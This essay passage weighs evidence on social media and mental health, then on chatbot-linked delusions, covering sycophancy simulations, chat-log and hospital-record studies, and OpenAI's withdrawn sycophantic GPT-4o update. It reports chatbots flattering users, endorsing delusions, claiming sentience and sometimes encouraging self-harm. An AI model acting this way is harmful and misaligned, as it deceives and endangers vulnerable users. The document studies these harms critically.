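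Lawyers may also prevent studies from starting. Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in written answers that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. He wrote that they often told him entire studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. In response to related allegations about deleted evidence, Meta has said that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If Sattizahn is right, published evidence is missing partly because Meta decided not to look for it, so Meta can't cite that absence as reassurance.

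### Two thresholds for significance

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta's researchers of requiring weaker evidence for benefits than for harms. In a 2010 paper on well-being, researchers at the company counted a benefit as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05. In 2020, Meta and a group of academics ran an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook before the US presidential election. Those people were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. They would have concluded that Facebook changed how people voted if they had used the 2010 threshold.

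The correction deals with the increased risk of false positives when researchers test more outcomes, a problem that also arose in the aspartame studies. The simplest method is to multiply every p-value by the number of tests, so with ten tests, a p-value of 0.015 becomes 0.15.

The election researchers used a less strict method, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. In its basic form, researchers rank their p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests and a 5% limit, the smallest must be at most 0.005, the second smallest at most 0.010, the third at most 0.015, and so on. They find the largest p-value that meets its own cut-off, then count it and every smaller one as significant. A p-value of 0.015 would pass as the fourth smallest of the ten, but fail as the smallest if the rest were far from significant.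 Each result's corrected figure, called a q-value, is the lowest false discovery rate at which the result would still count as significant.

The two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison. They are more than a decade apart, and standards in the social sciences tightened in between. The election study was a randomised trial, unlike the 2010 paper. The academics, not Meta, had the final say over the election analysis, and the team committed in advance to a threshold of 0.05 for the corrected figure. They also applied the correction to both flattering and unflattering results, so there is little reason to think that anyone chose it to hide this result. A convincing case of a double standard would need the same team to treat benefits and harms differently at about the same time.

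The comparison shows why simply counting significant results is a mistake. A count would include the 2010 benefit and omit the 2020 effect, although the evidence for the 2020 effect may be stronger. Nieman Lab reports that the estimated effect of giving up Facebook is equivalent to 2.6% of Trump voters staying at home or 1.3% switching to Joe Biden. The confidence interval runs from about a fifth of that effect to nearly twice it. Matthew Gentzkow of Stanford, who co-led the study, says in an article by SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that Facebook may have made people somewhat more likely to vote for Trump.

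Meta was less careful in describing other experiments from the same collaboration, which changed what users saw in their feeds. It wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that there was "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The experiments lasted a few months, and Gentzkow says the research does not rule out an effect over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that 63 temporary measures Meta had introduced reduced harmful content on the platform during the study, and that the reviewers did not know about them. They compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

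Tech Policy Press quotes Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed to observe it, as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but that the studies themselves were rigorous and transparent. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger doubts that anyone could repeat the studies, partly because Meta no longer has the same reasons to cooperate.

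### What happens when people take a break

The election experiment also measured participants' mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. The researchers randomly chose 27% of the participants and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

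People who gave up Facebook for the longer period improved by 0.060 standard deviations on the combined measure, and those who gave up Instagram improved by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of 52.4%. The average psychological intervention, such as a course of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, produces an improvement of 0.27.

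The Facebook result was still clearly significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Instagram result lost significance when its p-value rose from 0.016 to 0.139, because the researchers corrected for all 61 outcomes in the project, most of them political. The Instagram result is a better example for Bak-Coleman and colleagues than the vote result, since it would probably have counted as significant if the team had studied only mood. The team had specified the correction beforehand and reported both figures, but a reader who cares about mood has little reason to discount the mood result because the same survey asked about elections.

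The experiment's design helps answer Stone's objection to Mercury. Both groups took a break, so everyone knew they were in a deactivation study, and Meta measured whether people had stayed away. This should have reduced expectation effects, but Allcott and colleagues don't rule them out, because the longer break could still have led participants to expect more benefit.

Deactivation experiments can overstate harm for other reasons. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, fewer than 1% took part, and only people willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week could join. Those who get the most from Facebook would probably have refused, and they might have felt worse without it. The group that took the longer break could also earn $125 more, which may have improved some participants' moods.

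Other features of these experiments make them likely to understate harm:

- **Short breaks:** Five extra weeks may not undo the effects of ten years of use. Someone who develops an eating disorder at 14 won't necessarily recover by deleting an app at 20.
- **Other apps:** People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the trial mostly compared Instagram with its competitors. Facebook users cut their total app use by only about 9 minutes a day, although they spent 37 minutes less on Facebook.
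- **Everyone else:** A teenager who leaves alone may miss the conversations and invitations that her friends still share online. If they all left together, they might meet elsewhere. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the lone leaver to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. If 6% of users improved by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations.

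The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that the study found "little evidence" that social media hurts its users. This confuses the size of an effect with the strength of the evidence for it, since the Facebook result is strong evidence of a small average effect. The study is also more useful to sceptics than a null result, because its data are precise enough to exclude a large average effect of this particular break. For Instagram, the reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07.

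### Pooling the experiments

Two of the same researchers had led an earlier trial in which people left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reported that their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Many other trials have been much smaller, so researchers have tried to combine them in meta-analyses.

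The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088 from reducing social media use. The confidence interval just included zero, and he concluded that experiments should not be used to support a link between social media and mental health. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published on After Babel, a blog founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, objected that he had merged outcomes as different as satisfaction, loneliness and depression. A simpler problem with his conclusion is that his data were compatible with an effect three times as large as in the 2020 Facebook trial, as well as with no effect, since an interval centred on 0.088 that only just reaches zero must extend to almost 0.18.

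Later meta-analyses disagree partly because they include different interventions and outcomes. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered only complete abstinence and found no significant benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) found a small but significant benefit, and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) also found an improvement. In June 2026, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 experiments and found larger improvements than the large Meta trial had. Longer breaks were associated with larger improvements in depression, as one would expect if a few days are too short to help.

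| Evidence | Participants | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook trial, 2018 | 2,897 | about 0.09 (well-being) |
| Facebook trial, 2020 | 19,857 | 0.060 (mood) |
| Instagram trial, 2020 | 15,585 | 0.041 (mood) |
| 35 pooled experiments, 2026 | 7,160 | 0.22 (depression), 0.19 (anxiety), 0.36 (well-being) |

The last row needs some caution. Its experiments averaged only about 200 participants, and small trials tend to reach journals more easily when they find an effect. The meta-analysis included only experiments whose comparison group carried on as normal. That rule is reasonable, but it excluded the 2020 trials, whose comparison groups took a week off. Those trials had far more participants than all 35 experiments together and provided the most precise evidence, which happened to show a smaller effect.

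### The dispute over teenagers

Haidt argues that smartphones and social media have caused much of the recent decline in young people's mental health. In the United States, psychological distress among people aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. *An Overview of Social Media Experiments on Anxiety, Depression, and Well-Being* (Haidt and Rausch, 2024) points out that few researchers dispute that social media use is correlated with depression and anxiety, especially among girls and heavy users. Researchers disagree about how strong the correlation is and what causes it.

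In a 2019 study, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* that the evidence did not support his causal claims, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed more than 300 studies and said, in the passage that Zuckerberg quoted to the Senate, that the research "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescents' mental health "at the population level".

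The 0.4% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose half of all teenagers use a product that raises their yearly risk of depression from 2% to 3%. The product would cause a third of the cases among its users, but it would explain only about 0.1% of the variation in who becomes depressed, because most teenagers would have the same outcome with or without it. Orben and Przybylski's study also covered all kinds of screen use, which could dilute a stronger correlation for girls on social media.

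Odgers's objection applies to the reassuring correlations as well as the alarming ones. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. Correlational surveys alone therefore give either side little reason to be confident. The National Academies committee did not conclude that social media is safe, and its finding about the whole population is consistent with serious harm to some teenagers and benefits to others.

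Orben has since co-written *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), which argues that null or conflicting results from large experiments may reflect the complexity of social networks rather than an absence of effects. The warning is fair, but it would be a mistake to treat every null result as a sign of hidden harm, because no experiment could then count against the theory of harm, and it would be as hard to test as Fisher's gene.

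Some evidence comes closer to showing what happens when a whole community joins a platform. Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, which gave Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin a natural experiment. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, as Allcott and colleagues note. But Facebook had no news feed then, and the users studied were college students rather than 13-year-olds.

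Australia began barring under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms in December 2025. Because the rule applies to whole friendship groups, it could reveal effects that a trial of individual teenagers would miss. Counts of closed accounts can show whether companies comply, but not whether teenagers feel better. Researchers will need to compare under-16s with slightly older teenagers or with teenagers in other countries, and allow for children who evade the rule. *Deactivation Experiment*, by the New York University research centre CSMaP, describes plans for a global trial with partners, after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

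### Weak evidence on the critics' side

Some critics of the platforms also accept evidence that they would reject from a company. After the 2024 Senate hearing, James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the companies' denial of a causal link propaganda. He appealed to research, but also to polls, personal testimony and "basic common sense". Polls can show that parents are worried, but not that their worries are justified, just as Meta can't show that Instagram is good for teenagers by reporting that teenagers like it.

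The June 2026 meta-analysis estimates that a short-term reduction in social media use worldwide could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. Most of its experiments tested college-age people for one to three weeks, so the estimate requires extrapolating a long way, from student volunteers to the world's population. A company that used the same data to promise a 17.5% benefit from its own product would deserve scepticism.

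Critics could also overstate one result from the 2020 Instagram trial. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002), while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large. This fits the theory that Instagram is worst for young women, and the result would remain significant after a simple correction for the ten Instagram subgroups in the main analysis. However, the researchers had not specified this comparison in advance, and the differences between the age and gender groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.062). The result is a good reason to run a trial focused on young women.

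Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch make a stronger argument in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* when they separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents from the question of whether it caused the historical decline in their mental health. A summary by NYU Stern, the business school where they work, cites internal Meta research suggesting that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 receive unwanted sexual advances every week. This figure also comes from users' own reports, but people can report whether they received an advance much more reliably than whether an app made them depressed. Nobody needs a deactivation experiment to establish that Instagram was involved in an advance sent through it.

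Haidt and Rausch have also catalogued 31 internal Meta studies that reached the public through whistleblowers and lawsuits. People who wanted to expose harm had reason to release the most damaging documents, so the collection can't show what Meta's research found overall. Meta holds the rest and could publish it.

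## Chatbots and delusion: the evidence of harm and the evidence of safety

Chatbot companies such as Meta hold records that outsiders normally can't see, but users can save their own conversations and give them to researchers. Researchers have therefore been able to read what chatbots wrote to people who say the chatbots harmed them. Much of this research concerns "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. People with psychosis lose touch with reality and may have delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite strong evidence against them.

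Within weeks of talking with a chatbot in early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases of this kind, and some have led to lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Such stories can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

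### How agreement could produce a delusion

The usual suspect is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Companies train chatbots partly on users' feedback, and users often prefer answers that agree with them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. They simulated conversations between such a user and a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but the user starts out thinking each answer equally likely. Each round has four steps:

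1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
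4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact has a 60% chance of being alarming if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. An alarming report therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, because 1.5¹² is about 130, and odds of 130 to 1 are just over 99%. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

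The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With these settings, an impartial chatbot caused a catastrophic spiral in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate was significantly higher even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies, and it reached half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot has no aim of persuading the user, but if she happens to voice a doubt, it supports the doubt, which makes her more likely to voice it again. The researchers also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random instead of to please the user. It misled users too, but less often, so agreement did harm beyond that of false statements alone.

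It might seem that a chatbot restricted to true statements would be harmless. But it can still choose which truth to report. When the user voices a fear of vaccines, a sycophantic chatbot needs only one alarming fact out of two, and the chance of finding one is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. An impartial chatbot would give her an alarming fact only 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot gives her an alarming fact only if both facts are alarming, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. If p is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, then:

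chance of an alarming report = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This exceeds one half once p passes about 71%. The true reports tend to pull her back towards the truth below that point and push her further away above it. With these settings, a chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies should still leave roughly 15% of users 99% confident in the falsehood. That is far fewer than the half misled by one that lies, but far more than an impartial chatbot would mislead.

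Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. She spirals much less often, but when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, she still spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial one. Above that level, she notices the pattern and stops trusting the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that selects which truths to tell is more dangerous to her than one that lies, because the pattern is harder to spot.

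The simulation shows that someone could fall into such a spiral without being careless or irrational. It can't show how often real people do, and its user, unlike most people, has no friend, doctor or newspaper to consult. She also starts out undecided. If she started out 99% sure that vaccines are safe, she would rarely voice a doubt, so the chatbot would mostly agree with the truth and she would almost never spiral. The model therefore explains how a chatbot could harden a suspicion better than it explains how one could lead someone to a belief they had thought absurd.

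### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Some people sent their logs in response to a survey the researchers advertised, and others sent them through the Human Line Project. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events described in the logs. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

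The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against the codes. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. After allowing for chance, that is moderate agreement, but the human raters agreed with one another only slightly more. Two researchers also read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and removed the ones it had marked wrongly.

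Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and said that the user or the user's ideas had some grand significance in 37.5%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or helped with it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged them.

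The logs are good evidence that chatbots have encouraged suicidal people to self-harm, and nobody needs a randomised trial to conclude that they should not. The logs are much weaker evidence that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers had no logs from similar people who came to no harm to serve as a comparison group like Doll and Hill's. The figure for sycophancy, more than 70% of chatbot messages, is also hard to interpret because it includes messages in which the chatbot summarised what the user had said, as a good therapist does.

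Chatbots might only echo people who would have become delusional anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely from both the user and the chatbot, and this influence fades at a rate estimated from the chat logs. They compared how well the model fitted the data with and without the chatbot's influence on the user.

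The full version fitted far better. The standard measure of the difference was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant. Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first, but exceeded theirs after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest in total, because once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. If so, companies need to make chatbots better at abandoning their own earlier mistakes, as well as less agreeable.

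The test improves on anecdotes, but as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, it can't establish causation. If a user has gone two nights without sleep, her messages may become more delusional for hours while the chatbot merely follows along. The coding software also missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages, and about a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. If the software misses a delusional message and the chatbot plays along with it, the chatbot's reply reflects the user's state of mind better than the coded history does. The reply will then help predict her next message even if it has no effect on her.

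The two studies also seem to use the same 19 people's logs, so they should not count as independent confirmations. The obvious experiment would expose people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. A company that accepted only that experiment as proof would be demanding evidence that researchers could not ethically collect, as the tobacco companies did.

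### Reports from users and their families

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger collection of 185 reports from the same support group. People submitted them through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. About a third of all the reports mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, 17% mentioned the loss of a job, and four mentioned a suicide.

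The reports show that some people, or those close to them, blame chatbots for serious harm. They can't show how common such harm is, because the website was for reporting harm and nobody used it to say that a chatbot had helped them. The form for relatives also included direct questions about whether the person thought the AI was conscious and whether they had withdrawn from other people. Both were among the most common features of the reports, perhaps partly because of these questions. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their findings as an early safety signal, not as evidence of causation.

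Only 6% of the reports mentioned an earlier diagnosis of psychosis, but this may not mean that chatbots often affect healthy people, because the reports were brief and relatives may not know someone's medical history. Relatives mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in only 9% of their reports, compared with 55% of the reports by users themselves.

Doctors can check a patient's history properly, but they may still be unable to rule out other causes. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic for the first time while using GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. She had also just gone 36 hours without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed.

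### The Vanderbilt study

Studies of hospital records don't depend on people coming forward to complain. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and discarded irrelevant mentions. Two raters sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

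| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of all those who had received mental health care, or about 1 in 7,700. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them (64%), become the focus of a delusion in six, and brought on symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

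As an estimate of the risk to users, 1 in 7,700 could be much too low or much too high. Doctors usually learn about chatbot use only if they ask or the patient brings it up. If they recorded it for only one in ten affected patients, the true number of affected patients would be 280. Many of the 215,712 patients may never have used a chatbot, which would also make the rate among users higher. But people in psychiatric care are probably more vulnerable than most users, so the rate among all users could be lower.

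The study can't show that chatbots made anyone worse, either. Its raters put patients in the AI psychosis group because their notes described chatbot use as worsening their psychosis. The finding that chatbots mostly amplified symptoms therefore reflects what the staff who wrote the notes believed and how the raters interpreted those notes. The staff's beliefs deserve some weight, but they can't replace a comparison with similar patients who didn't use a chatbot.

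Growing chatbot use could explain the timing of the cases, which looks like evidence against GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. The study covered about 17 months before the model's release and 23 months after it, and chatbot use grew throughout. If average use was four and a half times as high in the later period, about 24 of the 28 cases would have fallen in that period even if the risk from using a chatbot had never changed. Press coverage in 2025 probably also made doctors more likely to ask about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues note that their design can't establish causation.

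The high share of first episodes is the most interesting result, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but doctors may also record more about what preceded a first episode than a later one. They could check this by asking every patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbots.

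The researchers report that the AI psychosis group did not differ significantly from the others in psychiatric history, but the groups were very small. In the AI psychosis group, 57% of patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, compared with 82% of the neutral group, so the study can't rule out a large difference.

Some descriptions of the study went further than its evidence. An earlier draft, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon" and concluded that AI most often "exacerbated an existing condition". The published version is more cautious, but Psychiatric News still referred to "AI-induced psychosis". Reporting "little evidence" of harm as "no evidence" is the same kind of error in the opposite direction.

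According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, Danish researchers searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings, in the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Moore and colleagues report that they found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. That is about 1 in 1,400, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish researchers did not limit their search to psychosis.

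Some psychiatrists doubt that the problem is widespread. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous of Harvard Medical School says that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news but did not see one. His experience is a fair reason to doubt that AI psychosis is common, but it is an anecdote, like the stories that first worried people. If about 1 psychiatric patient in 7,700 is affected, most psychiatrists will rarely see a case. At Vanderbilt, however, a rise in such patients led the team to search their records.

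### When the metrics looked good

The main evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains why the company's checks did not catch the problem. Its automated tests "generally looked good", and in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call", according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

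The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). A more basic fault was that none of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, so good results could not show that the model was free of it. The A/B tests measured whether people liked the model. Because flattery can make people like a model more, a more sycophantic model should do well on such a test, even if it is worse for its users.

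The testers' unease was vague, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. A company that cancelled every release that felt slightly off to someone would release very little, but OpenAI could have treated the unease as a reason to test for sycophancy before the release. OpenAI published this account of its own failure, which makes the account more credible than the company's favourable claims about itself.

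The episode shows that OpenAI's release process was unreliable, not that the update made anyone delusional. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, people mostly dated the start of the harm to between April and September 2025. But the update lasted only a few days, the number of users was rising, and OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations, so we can't separate these possible causes using the dates.

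### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

Six months later, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of its active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

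Among 800 million people, hundreds of thousands would be psychotic or manic in any week even without chatbots, so critics can't treat these numbers as a count of people harmed. People who become delusional may also not show it in a way that OpenAI's software recognises, which means the company's defenders can't treat 0.07% as reassuringly small. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a single week, so the three percentages could be similar or different whatever the true risk.

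Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for publishing these shares without figures from earlier months. He had a good point, because one week's figure can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, and OpenAI has the records to calculate the earlier figures.

Alongside the estimates, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The share of responses that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% on test prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% on those related to suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

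The grading was not independent. Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises* reports that experts working with OpenAI helped write the ideal responses and graded how well the model handled sensitive conversations. Clinicians are the right people to ask, and there is no sign that they graded dishonestly. But OpenAI chose the experts, decided what counted as desired behaviour and published the result. Critics would have asked for an outside test if a tobacco company had assessed its own filters this way, and they can fairly ask for one here.

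The choice of test cases also matters. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates improvement because chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. If researchers pick conversations in which a model happened to fail, the same model will probably do better on them the second time.

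### Independent tests

An independent test shows how large this effect can be. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave a chatbot each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, asked it for the next reply, and had another model judge whether the reply showed behaviour linked to delusion, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient. In the original conversations, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed such behaviour. Most of these replies came from GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50%, although nobody had improved the model.

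The researchers had expected a drop because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which the test left out. Still, bad replies fell from 86% to 50%, a 42% reduction, without a new model. OpenAI's failures on psychosis prompts fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, which is probably too large to explain in this way. Later OpenAI models also did much better than GPT-4o on the independent test, so at least some of the improvement is likely to be real.

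*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users instead. The researchers drew on 40 real case reports to create 30 characters, played by a language model, who became more distressed over a 16-turn conversation. Each character had a version with a delusion and one without, so the researchers could see what difference the delusion made.

| Test | Model | Replies with the unwanted behaviour |
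|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, replayed | Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86% |
| | Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| | GPT-4o, run again | 50% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| Simulated users with delusions | Three smaller open models | 53% to 61% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 41% |
| | GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | under 5% |

The percentages from the two tests are not directly comparable. The replayed conversations already contain replies from a chatbot that played along with the delusion, so a new model has to contradict what appear to be its own earlier statements. With simulated users, each model starts a new conversation and can avoid endorsing the delusion from the start. The replay test also counts a wider range of behaviour.

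In the simulations, every model confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of replies when the user had no delusion. Some of the results for users with delusions are alarming. The weaker models identified distress about equally well with or without a delusion, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to step in when the distress was part of one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B described self-harm as dangerous in an ordinary conversation, but as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

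On the replayed conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusion-linked behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-5.4 showed much less than any of them. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. A company that tests only short conversations will therefore probably overestimate how safe its chatbot is in the long conversations that people describe in reports of harm.

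Outside tests also go out of date quickly. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers without knowing which version wrote them. The researchers tested three versions with 79 prompts based on symptoms of psychosis, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. They judged that every version gave inappropriate answers at a rate that would be unacceptable in a clinic. But OpenAI had released at least two more versions since the test, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. The newest models in the replay test, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors now.

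That delay favours the companies, which can answer any bad result by saying it concerns an old model. This may be true, and a critic who quotes results for GPT-4o as if they described today's chatbots is mistaken. But a new model has no independent safety record on the day of its release. Companies such as OpenAI could shorten the delay by giving outside researchers early access to their models.

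### From better replies to healthier users

A better score shows that a chatbot gives better replies to a set of test messages, but not that fewer people become delusional. Neither test could detect a benefit to users, however large, because the user's side of the conversation can't improve or worsen in response to the chatbot, as a real person's might. The replayed users' messages stay the same whatever the new model replies, and the simulated users become more distressed on a fixed schedule.

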